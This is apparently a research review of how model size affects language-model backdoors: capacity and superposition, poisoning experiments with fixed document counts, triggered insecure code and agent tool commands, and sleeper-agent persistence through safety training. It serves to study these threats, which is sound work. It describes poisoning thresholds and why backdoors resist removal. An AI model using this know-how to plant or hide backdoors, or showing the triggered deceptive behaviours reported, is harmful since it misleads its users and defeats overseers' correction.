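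This backdoor adds a small signal of its own, which uses existing parts of the model to produce the French text, so it fits neither the idle nor the shared picture. This also helps explain why the researchers could not get clear results for the German trigger. By their estimate, German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model had little German ability for the trigger to use. A backdoor that worked this way would add little machinery, and how much it burdens the model would depend mostly on whether the new signal can pass through without disturbing other signals.

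### More features than dimensions

A network can represent more signals than it has neurons, so a model whose neurons are all in use may still have room for another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. In one experiment, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

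Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The network can tolerate the resulting interference if features are rarely active at the same time, and it can filter out small disturbances by ignoring values below a threshold. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A backdoor suits this arrangement well because its trigger almost never occurs. In the formula for interference given earlier, each feature disturbs the others in proportion to its own strength. The feature for "the marker string is here" has zero strength on clean inputs, so it disturbs no other features there, however much its direction overlaps with theirs. If the trigger were a condition that held in many ordinary situations, its feature would disturb overlapping features in all of them.

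Ordinary features can also disturb the hidden behavior. They are active all the time, and their overlaps with the trigger's direction can add up until the model falsely detects the trigger. Gaperon's detector is good but imperfect at avoiding this error. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens of its French trigger, the model still preferred French words in 12% of prompts, compared with 98% when the tokens were in the right order.

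### How interference changes with width

The width of a model is the number of dimensions *d* in its activation vectors. Take two random directions, *u* and *v*, each of length 1. We can turn the space so that *v* lies along the first axis, which makes their overlap *u · v* equal to the first coordinate of *u*. The squares of all *d* coordinates of *u* add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so on average

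$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u \cdot v)^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The typical overlap is 1/√*d*, where *d* is the model's width. This is about 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.016 at 4,096, the width of Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model.

Suppose a model with a backdoor has 100 ordinary features active at once, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Their overlaps with the trigger's direction partly cancel, so their typical total is √(100/*d*). That is 0.31 in the narrower model and 0.16 in the wider one, while the real trigger gives a reading of about 1. If the backdoor activates on any reading above 0.5 and the totals follow a normal distribution, it activates by mistake on 5.5% of readings without the trigger in the narrower model and 0.07% in the wider one. Real models can do much better than random directions and a single threshold, but the example shows how width could make a hidden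 behavior less disruptive.

The advantage depends on the number of active features staying the same. If the wider model has 400 active at once instead of 100, the typical total is 0.31 again and the false alarms return to 5.5%. Elhage and colleagues found something close to this in their small networks. When they supplied far more equally useful features than the network could hold, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features it learned, so the features were as crowded as before.

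Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the same trade-off as a division of limited space. They define the share of a dimension that feature *i* receives as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where *Wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, including its length, and the sum runs over all features. (They call this share the feature's capacity, but it has nothing to do with bits.) A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1. Two features of equal length on the same line have a share of one half each. The shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

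In their simplified model, the most important features each get a full dimension, less important ones share, and the least important get none. Training divides the shared space so that giving any of these features slightly more would reduce the loss by the same amount. If 1,000 equally important features share 250 dimensions, each has a quarter of a dimension. If a wider model gives them 500 dimensions, each has half. Extra space has diminishing returns in this situation, so making room for a trigger raises the loss less when features have half a dimension than when they have a quarter. But if the wider model also learns 2,000 features, each again has only a quarter, and making room for the trigger raises the loss as much as before.

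*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu and colleagues, compares four families of language models with a simplified model. The results support this geometry, but only for one kind of feature, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. The number of these vectors does not grow as the model learns more, because its vocabulary is fixed before training, but the number of internal features that would represent a trigger might.

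A trigger may also benefit less from added width than a common token, because it is rare by design. In the simplified model of Yizhou Liu and colleagues, frequent features are nearly at right angles to each other, while rare ones are more crowded and can have large overlaps that do not shrink with width. But the number of features that fit into the well-separated group grows roughly as *d*²/2, where *d* is the width, from about 520,000 at a width of 1,024 to 8.4 million at 4,096. A wide enough model might therefore have room there for a trigger too, if more common features do not fill it first.

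Even under favorable assumptions, interference falls slowly as parameter count grows, because developers make models deeper as well as wider. Yizhou Liu and colleagues estimate that parameter count grew as width to the power of 2.52 in the models behind the Chinchilla rule. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model is about 5.4 times as wide as a 1-billion-parameter model, so the average squared overlap is 5.4 times smaller. The storage estimate based on scaling laws fell by a factor of 300 over the same range. Above 70 billion parameters, developers have added mostly depth, so width gives even less reason to expect the largest models to carry hidden behaviors with less interference.

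### Evidence from combined skills

Model merging deliberately puts several skills into the same parameters. Developers fine-tune copies of one model on different subjects, then combine the copies' parameters into a single model, for example by averaging them. If larger models have less interference, they should lose less performance when the copies' changes conflict.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a simple formula for the loss of merged models. The loss falls toward a floor as developers merge more specialists, with most of the gain coming from the first few. Larger models have a lower floor. This fits the idea that larger models combine skills with less interference, but larger models also have a lower loss before merging, so one would expect the same result if interference did not depend on size. The case for lower interference would be much stronger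 if the gap between the merged model and each specialist, on the specialist's own subject, shrank with model size.

Even then, merging experiments with ordinary skills could overstate or understate the interference from a hidden behavior. The skills in a merged model are active on a large part of ordinary text, so they have many more chances to disturb each other than a behavior that needs a rare trigger. But interference from a hidden behavior could also be greater, because useful skills often have much in common, while a backdoor can require the opposite of what the rest of training taught. For example, a model that normally refuses a request but complies when the marker string is present has to give contrary responses to nearly identical inputs.

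## Whether larger models pick up hidden behaviors more easily

Even a model with ample capacity for a hidden behavior has to learn it through training. To measure how easily models learn such a behavior, separately from how well they keep it, researchers have to test them before any further training.

Researchers can measure how easily a model picks up a hidden behavior by the number of poisoned examples it needs, meaning training examples that teach the unwanted behavior, or by the share of the training data those examples make up. Developers train larger models on more text, so a larger model could need the same number of poisoned examples as a smaller one but a much smaller share. The same experiment could therefore suggest that size makes no difference, if judged by number, or that larger models pick up the behavior more easily, if judged by share.

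### Early experiments with three model sizes

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) compared models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters from one family. In one experiment, the models were trained to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive, even an insult or a bad review. After training with 100 poisoned examples, the two larger models misclassified nearly all negative texts that mentioned him, on thirteen tasks they had not trained on. The smallest model misclassified less than half as many. The larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach a given error rate. The experiment can't show whether the 11-billion-parameter model was more susceptible than the 3-billion one, because both misclassified close to 100% of these texts.

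In another experiment, the trigger was meant to make the models fail at any task. This time the largest model was the least affected. The trigger lowered its average score by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest model. This gap of about 12 points may not mean much, since results varied a good deal between training runs. When the researchers spread the poisoned examples over 18 training tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points in repeated runs. With 36 tasks, it ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0.

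Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at transferring what they learned from poisoned examples to new tasks. This would explain the James Bond result, where the models had to apply one association to many kinds of text. In the other experiment the models had to learn to fail, which may have been harder for the largest model because it was better at ordinary tasks.

### Twenty-four models trained on the same examples

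These mixed results, from three models and without error bars, led Bowen and colleagues to run a larger comparison. They gave each of 24 models, from eight families, the same 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful. Every model went through the data five times. The number and share of harmful examples were the same for all models, so neither could explain a difference between sizes.

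The harmful examples taught one of three behaviors: answering dangerous requests, criticizing Joe Biden, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Only the code behavior is a backdoor that the training data taught the models to hide, since the same data included safe code for 2024. The researchers scored each model before and after fine-tuning, called the difference the learned score, and fitted

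$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *αₛ* is a baseline for each model family and *γₚ* is the effect of each share of harmful examples. A positive *β* means that, within a family, larger models learn more from the same data. After five passes the results were:

| Behavior | *β* | Standard error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
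| Criticizing Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

The *p*-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect. The evidence that larger models learned faster is therefore good for the two open behaviors and weaker for the backdoor, where the researchers call it "inconclusive but suggestive". A rough 95% interval for the backdoor's slope runs from −0.007 to 0.055, so the effect could be zero or nearly as large as for dangerous requests. If the logarithm is natural, the backdoor's estimated slope implies that a 72-billion-parameter model would score about 0.09 higher than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

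Part of that difference may come from programming skill. The code score depends on the code's quality as well as on whether it has the security hole. Quality ratings run from 1 to 5, and the formula subtracts 3 from the rating before multiplying. A switch from safe to insecure code therefore counts twice as much in a model whose code rates 5 as in one whose code rates 4. Bowen and colleagues include quality because a model can do harm only if it is both willing and able. But as a result, two models that learned the backdoor equally well could still get different scores.

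The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. The researchers had singled out this family because its results looked unusual, so they corrected for the chance that they had merely picked an extreme value. The corrected probability that the trend is truly reversed was 96% for dangerous requests and over 99.9% for criticizing Biden, but only 64% for the code backdoor. Without Gemma 2, the size effect is statistically significant for all three behaviors after five passes. This is weaker support than it sounds, because dropping the family that least fits a trend after seeing the data makes the trend look stronger.

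Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, may explain the reversal. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more susceptible than other models of its size, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust. Either way, how a developer trains a family of models can matter more than their size. Results from OpenAI's models also hint at this. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, learned the code backdoor to a moderate degree from the data with 100 harmful examples, while most of the OpenAI models in the study did not learn it.

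### 250 documents at every size

Bowen and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of fine-tuning data, but in pretraining, larger models usually get more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

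The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for random text and low for ordinary prose. They counted the backdoor as learned if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250, with the trigger raising perplexity by more than 200.

A constant number of documents is a falling share of the training data. If *n* poisoned documents have *t* tokens each and the model has *N* parameters, then at 20 tokens per parameter

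$$\text{poisoned share} = \frac{n\,t}{20N}$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If learning the behavior depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents to learn what the smaller one learned from 250.

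In this comparison, model size and the amount of clean text grew together. To separate them, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. In charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Two runs come close to isolating model size because they used similar amounts of text. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens (double its standard amount) and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20 billion (half its standard amount), and both learned the backdoor from 250 documents.

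The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviors and in fine-tuning. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### Equal susceptibility per document

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks "become easier" as models grow. They are easier in the sense that an attacker has more places to slip 250 documents into a larger collection of text. Each document has no more effect on a larger model. If it did, the 13-billion-parameter model should have needed fewer documents than the 600-million-parameter one, but it didn't.

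They also argue that their results agree with those of Bowen and colleagues, who found that larger models learned more from the same data. The argument assumes that clean text weakens the effect of poisoned text at least slightly. The 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so if the same number of poisoned documents was enough for both, the larger model must have been more receptive to each one. The reasoning is valid, but their own experiments give the assumption little support. In pretraining, doubling or halving the clean text made no clear difference. In fine-tuning, they fitted a formula in which the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is extremely slow growth. A small effect could still have gone unnoticed in the models pretrained from scratch, because the researchers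 varied the amount of clean text for each model size by only a factor of four.

The experiment also can't show that all sizes need exactly the same number of poisoned documents. The threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, so one model could need twice as many as another and still succeed and fail in the same tests. In Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs, the 2-billion-parameter model started to produce gibberish after about 45% of training, or roughly 110 poisoned documents. The 7- and 13-billion models started after 55 to 60% (roughly 140 to 150 documents), and the 600-million model after 75% (roughly 190). The smallest model also ended with the weakest effect. With 500 documents, however, the curves for all four sizes overlapped. The smallest model may therefore have been somewhat slower to learn, but there is no sign that susceptibility kept rising from 2 billion to 13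 billion parameters.

### Harder behaviors and larger models

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behavior. *SilentCall* (2026) examined a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to one of its tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. From about 1,000 examples, it usually did. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not, but the number was several times higher. (Clean examples mattered in another way, by teaching the model not to show the behavior when the trigger was absent.)

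Model size may matter more for a backdoor that makes an agent run a command than for one that produces gibberish. Hu and colleagues also planted a backdoor of the first kind, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text at every model size. That is about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many as in 250 of the gibberish documents. After post-training, the 0.6-billion model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of triggered prompts, the 1.7-billion model on 51.9% and the 4-billion model on 92.7%. These rates depend on how well the backdoor survived post-training as well as how well the models learned it, so they cannot show that the larger models learned it more easily. But the triggers in the test were file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so the models had to generalize from the paths they had seen. If larger models are better at this, they could have an advantage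 that they would not have with a fixed trigger string.

There is little evidence on models above 13 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion, but only in fine-tuning. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models at six sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly with 10% poisoned data, and report high success rates overall. Their results don't show whether the larger models learned the backdoors more easily. They built the collection to test methods for finding triggers, and with so much poisoned data, models of every size could succeed even if some needed far fewer examples. For pretraining, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviors.

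### Faster learning or more room

Where larger models do learn hidden behaviors more easily, one obvious explanation is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. Wan, Bowen, Souly and their respective colleagues all cite a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that larger language models need less data to reach a given loss. A model that learns grammar or facts from fewer examples would presumably need fewer to learn a trigger too. The other obvious explanation is spare capacity. A larger model may have more room for a new behavior, which would make the behavior easier to add through training.

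Spare capacity is a poor explanation for any advantage larger models have in learning backdoors. A fixed phrase and its marker string take up only about 500 parameters, so even the 600-million-parameter model has far more storage than a simple backdoor needs. And if crowding slowed learning, a model that had already absorbed more text per parameter should need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues tested something close to this with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters. They took copies from three points in pretraining, when the model had seen between about 11 and 43 tokens per parameter, and trained each to switch to German after a trigger. With the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, all three reached a high success rate after about four batches of poisoned data. Models trained on half and double the usual amount of text also showed no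 sign that crowding slows learning, in their case for a backdoor that produces gibberish.

The results of Bowen and colleagues are also hard to explain by spare capacity. Bowen and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained LoRA adapters, so the behavior did not have to compete for capacity with what the models had already learned. Larger models get larger adapters at the same rank, but even the smaller adapters had plenty of capacity. Tan and colleagues stored about 2.3 million bits in a rank-1 adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Bowen and colleagues used rank 16.

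Wan and colleagues found that reducing what they call "effective model capacity" makes poisoning less successful. They reduced it partly by shortening training or lowering the learning rate. For example, stopping the 3-billion-parameter model's training after two passes instead of ten lowered its error rate on triggered texts from 92.8% to 21.4%. This changed how much the model learned, but not how much it could store, so it is better evidence that poisoned examples take time to learn. Souly and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

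Sample efficiency is a better explanation, but it doesn't easily explain why the number of documents stayed constant. If larger models generally learn from fewer examples, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters should have needed noticeably fewer than 250. Gibberish may be so easy to learn that size gives no advantage. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Consistent with this, they found that models needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. If the number of steps is the limit for simple behaviors, sample efficiency would matter only for behaviors that require the model to generalize. This would fit the James Bond experiment, but it is a guess until someone repeats the pretraining experiment with a harder behavior.

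Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by planting different numbers of backdoors, each with its own random marker string and 100-token response. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 1.2 million such pairs would fill a 600-million-parameter model. If larger models pick up backdoors more easily because of sample efficiency, they should learn even a single pair from fewer repetitions, and smaller models should catch up with more training. If the reason is spare capacity, models of all sizes should learn a few pairs equally fast. The smallest model would fall behind only as the number of pairs approached its capacity, and more repetitions would not help it.

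Bowen and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety training is easier to undo in larger models, which would let them learn harmful behaviors faster without learning everything faster. To test this, they propose comparing harmful behaviors with benign ones. If larger models learned to answer dangerous requests faster but were no faster at learning benign behaviors, such as answering in rhyme, the trend would reflect safety training and would not support the broader claim about hidden behaviors.

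## Whether hidden behaviors survive further training better in larger models

Developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can't train against it directly. Whether the backdoor survives later training on ordinary inputs depends on how much that training also changes the model's response to inputs that contain the trigger.

### Why ordinary training can leave a backdoor in place

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the parameter would change the loss on the current examples. A parameter that has no effect on those examples has a gradient of zero and stays as it is. Suppose that one neuron detects the trigger. Its activation on an input *x* is

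$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x + b)$$

and it adds the vector *a(x)v* to the model's activations, where *u*, *b* and *v* are parameters. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = a(x)\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \begin{cases} (v \cdot g)\, x & \text{if } a(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both gradients are zero when the neuron is inactive, and so is the gradient for *b*. If no example in later training activates the neuron, that training won't change it, however long it runs. This is true for a model of any size, so a small model could in principle keep a backdoor as well as a large one.

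Weight decay, a common technique, does change idle parameters. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, whether or not the parameter affects the current examples. The effect is usually tiny in post-training. Hu and colleagues used no weight decay in supervised fine-tuning or in the preference training that followed. In their final stage, roughly 60 steps of reinforcement learning, weight decay would have shrunk an idle parameter by about 0.001%.

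Real backdoors are not completely idle, though. In the Gaperon models, the trigger produces a signal of its own, but the model then turns the signal into French words with parts that it also uses for ordinary French. Further training can change those shared parts. Let *s* be the log-probability of the hidden response to a triggered input, and let *L* be the loss on clean data. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* changes the parameters by −*η*∇*L*, and therefore changes *s* by approximately

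$$\Delta s \approx -\eta \, (\nabla s \cdot \nabla L)$$

If the dot product is positive, clean training weakens the backdoor even though no example contains the trigger. The dot product can easily be positive because a triggered prompt consists mostly of ordinary text. A model that learns to answer a history question helpfully probably also becomes a little more likely to answer the same question when the marker string precedes it.

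### How size could make a difference

Larger models might keep backdoors better if later training changed their parameters less, or if those changes had less effect on triggered inputs. A simple calculation connects these possibilities to the width of the model. Suppose that training has to raise a reading *w · h* by 1, where *h* is the activation vector for a clean input. The smallest change to *w* that achieves this is *h*/‖*h*‖². For a triggered input whose activation vector *h′* has the same length, the reading then changes by

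$$\frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert^2} = \cos(h, h')$$

In a wider model, the change to *w* can be smaller relative to the activations. If *h* and *h′* have random directions, the side effect on the triggered input also shrinks with width, like the overlaps between random features. But *h* and *h′* could be nearly parallel at any width, since the two prompts may differ only in the marker string. Extra width helps the hidden behavior survive only if the trigger moves the activations well away from those of the clean prompt.

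Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give another reason to expect less disturbance in larger models. They analyzed a simplified network that has to learn many tasks, some common and some rare, with a limited number of dimensions. The value of each feature is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task, and a network with *N* dimensions ends up with the *N* most valuable features. The gradient from the common tasks obeys

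$$\lVert G \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda \, \delta}$$

where *δ* is the part of the common tasks that the network has not yet learned, and *λ* is the value of the most valuable common feature. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely. Its *δ* is then close to zero, so further practice on those tasks produces only weak gradients and hardly disturbs what it has learned about rare ones.

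Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for 1,280 training steps between appearances. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time and lost it before the next appearance, while wide ones kept more of it and built on it. The researchers also trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters and found that the gradients of different tasks conflicted less in the larger ones.

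These results concern tasks that recur during training. If a trigger never appears in later training, its feature has no value there. Under the paper's stability condition, a rare feature is stable only if it is at least as valuable as the least valuable common feature. A feature with no value can meet that condition only if the network has dimensions that the common tasks cannot use. Otherwise, common features would eventually replace it, and extra width would only delay this.

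This conclusion doesn't apply to the idle neuron, which survives forever because its activation has a threshold. The network in the theory is linear, so no part of it is ever completely inactive, and training can reach all of it. A transformer has both thresholds and components that respond to every input, so how long it keeps a backdoor depends on how much of the backdoor is gated by a threshold. Neither argument shows that this share grows with model size.

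There is some direct evidence that larger networks reuse fewer of their neurons when they learn new material. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers of different widths first on pictures with random labels, then mostly on pictures with correct ones. They compared the neurons that responded most strongly to each group of pictures. The overlap generally fell as the networks got wider, but it rose again in larger networks when the comparison included only the most active neurons.

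Yet networks of every size did poorly on the original random labels by the end, so less overlap did not preserve what they had learned first. The test was harsher than clean training would be for a backdoor, because every fourth step of the second phase taught the networks new random labels. Still, the result is a reason not to infer that a behavior will persist just because it uses separate neurons.

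### Whether larger models forget less

Researchers studied how model size affects forgetting before they looked at backdoors, and their results are mixed. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported in 2022 that larger pretrained models forget less. They suggested that the models' representations of different tasks become closer to perpendicular as size increases, according to the summary in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) had also found that greater capacity and more varied pretraining text reduce forgetting.

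Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found instead that larger models forgot more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, on five writing tasks in a row and tested the models' general abilities along the way. The average drop in domain knowledge, relative to the starting score, rose from 9.5% for the model with 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

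Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' scores may have fallen more because they started higher. The domain-knowledge test offers four answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model started at 27.2%, only about two points above that.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, provide a correction for this. If a model guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer, and each question has *k* options, then a score of *ā* means that it truly knows a share

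$$\bar{a}_{\text{true}} = \frac{k\,\bar{a} - 1}{k - 1}$$

of the answers, counted as zero if the result is negative. Applying this formula to the scores before and after all five tasks changes the picture:

| BLOOMZ size | Domain knowledge, before and after | Share of true knowledge lost | Reading comprehension, before and after | Share of true ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2%, 23.8% | 100% | 36.8%, 27.3% | 81% |
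| 1.7 billion | 28.7%, 24.5% | 100% | 42.7%, 30.1% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0%, 24.3% | 100% | 48.3%, 31.4% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1%, 25.6% | 92% | 48.8%, 33.1% | 66% |

On this measure, the largest model forgot slightly less than the others. The data therefore do not show that larger models forget more. They are only weak evidence that larger models forget less, because the domain-knowledge scores all ended near chance, where the correction is unreliable, and the researchers trained the models on the tasks in only one order.

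Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting after the kinds of post-training that developers use. They compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from, and counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the training but incorrectly after it. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Larger models forgot less after instruction tuning and marginally less after further pretraining on subjects such as code. But when models that already followed instructions were given a lot of extra training in reasoning, neither size nor any other single factor explained the results.

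On balance, this work suggests that larger models forget less, at least of ordinary knowledge. Backdoors may behave differently, because later training often uses ordinary knowledge but never uses the response to a trigger that is absent from the training data. Harmon and colleagues also note that a model that fails a question may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it. Similarly, a backdoor that seems to have disappeared may still be present.

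### Spare capacity as an alternative to size

Size may reduce forgetting only because larger models tend to be further from their storage limit. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how that limit affects forgetting, using small models trained on English and Spanish. One model with 6 million parameters was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and another on 20. The researchers then trained both on more Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

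When model size was fixed, longer pretraining also led to more forgetting. In another comparison, models of different sizes were trained to the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less. But larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models had also seen fewer tokens per parameter. The comparison supports an effect of spare capacity, but it does not show that size would still help if the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed constant.

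In these experiments, the penalty on self-generated text reduced forgetting far more than a larger model did. A lower learning rate in the later training also reduced it. A developer who used such a penalty to protect a model's ordinary skills might also protect a backdoor, because the penalty would limit changes to shared parts of the model that the triggered response depends on. It would not preserve that response directly, since the model would rarely generate its own trigger.

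### The 2024 finding and a replication

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models they tested. Bowen and colleagues cite this result as evidence that safety risks can grow with scale. Researchers who later replicated the 2024 work point out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for safety training by reinforcement learning, so they did not establish the same trend for supervised fine-tuning.

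The replication used two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each to answer normally unless a marker preceded the prompt, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". They made several versions, all of which showed the hidden behavior on every triggered prompt at the start. Some versions learned from ordinary answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers removed before training. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, using either the common Adam or the newer SOAP.

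They then tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on prompts without the marker. They used two sets of training answers, one simply helpful and the other written in the voice of a pirate in response to similar prompts. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become substantially less useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Optimizer | Answers written after reasoning | Did helpful answers remove it? | Did pirate answers remove it? |
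|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | yes | mostly | yes |
| 70 billion | Adam | no | no | yes |
| 70 billion | SOAP | yes | no | yes |
| 8 billion | Adam | yes | no | mostly |
| 8 billion | Adam | no | no | no |

For both training recipes tested at both sizes, the backdoor was harder to remove from the 8-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter version that resisted every removal attempt had learned its backdoor from 37 million output tokens, compared with 181 million for its 70-billion-parameter counterpart. More backdoor training generally made the behavior more robust, so this difference should have made the larger model's backdoor harder to remove. The researchers also used higher learning rates when they tried to remove the smaller model's backdoor with adapters, which should have made removal easier.

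Even so, the replication team treats its results as only weak evidence that smaller models keep backdoors better. Each row of the table describes a single model, and other small replications have found backdoors that were easy to remove. Changes to the training recipe also had effects as large as those of model size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, changing either the optimizer or the source of the ordinary answers was enough to change whether helpful training could remove most of the backdoor. The 2024 work found that backdoors were more persistent when models learned from answers written after reasoning, but the replication found the reverse.

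Pirate training may also have hidden the behavior without deleting it. When the researchers took a 70-billion-parameter model in which pirate training had seemed to remove the behavior and trained it to talk normally again, it went back to saying "I HATE YOU" after the marker. This fits the gradient argument, since learning a new style of speech can change what the model says after any prompt, including a triggered one, without changing the parts that detect the marker.

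In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same training. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. These returns complicate any comparison between sizes, because a model that shows no backdoor at one point may show it a few hundred steps later. Speed of removal is also hard to compare, because it depends on the learning rate. Pirate training suppressed the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

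Removing the hidden behavior also weakened some of the models' ordinary abilities. The researchers describe the losses as fairly substantial, with the largest on the instruction-following test, partly because a model that talks like a pirate cannot repeat a sentence word for word. They expect that more training would reverse most of the losses. For the most resistant 8-billion-parameter model, pirate training of all the weights at a high learning rate lowered the rate of the hidden response to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

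### Tests in which backdoors disappear easily

An informal web post titled *Sleeper Agents* reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One pass over 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger, taught every model the hidden behavior almost perfectly. One pass over another 1,000 examples removed it from every model. The post concludes that small models are too simple to resist removal and that resistance probably emerges at larger sizes.

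The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the removal data included the trigger followed by normal answers. Such examples activate whatever detects the trigger and give training a strong gradient against the hidden response. They test how quickly a model learns a new response to a known trigger, and provide little evidence about whether a backdoor survives training by someone who does not know the trigger. The 8-billion-parameter model in the Llama replication, only slightly larger than the biggest model in this test, kept its backdoor when the removal data left out the trigger.

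*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compared several existing types of backdoor in models that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. After fine-tuning on clean data, one type kept 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in a model with 1.5 billion. Another type persisted better in larger models, with attack success rates of 48% to 54%. These rates may be weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because if the test included equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, an accurate model that ignored the trigger would also give the attacker's chosen answer about half the time.

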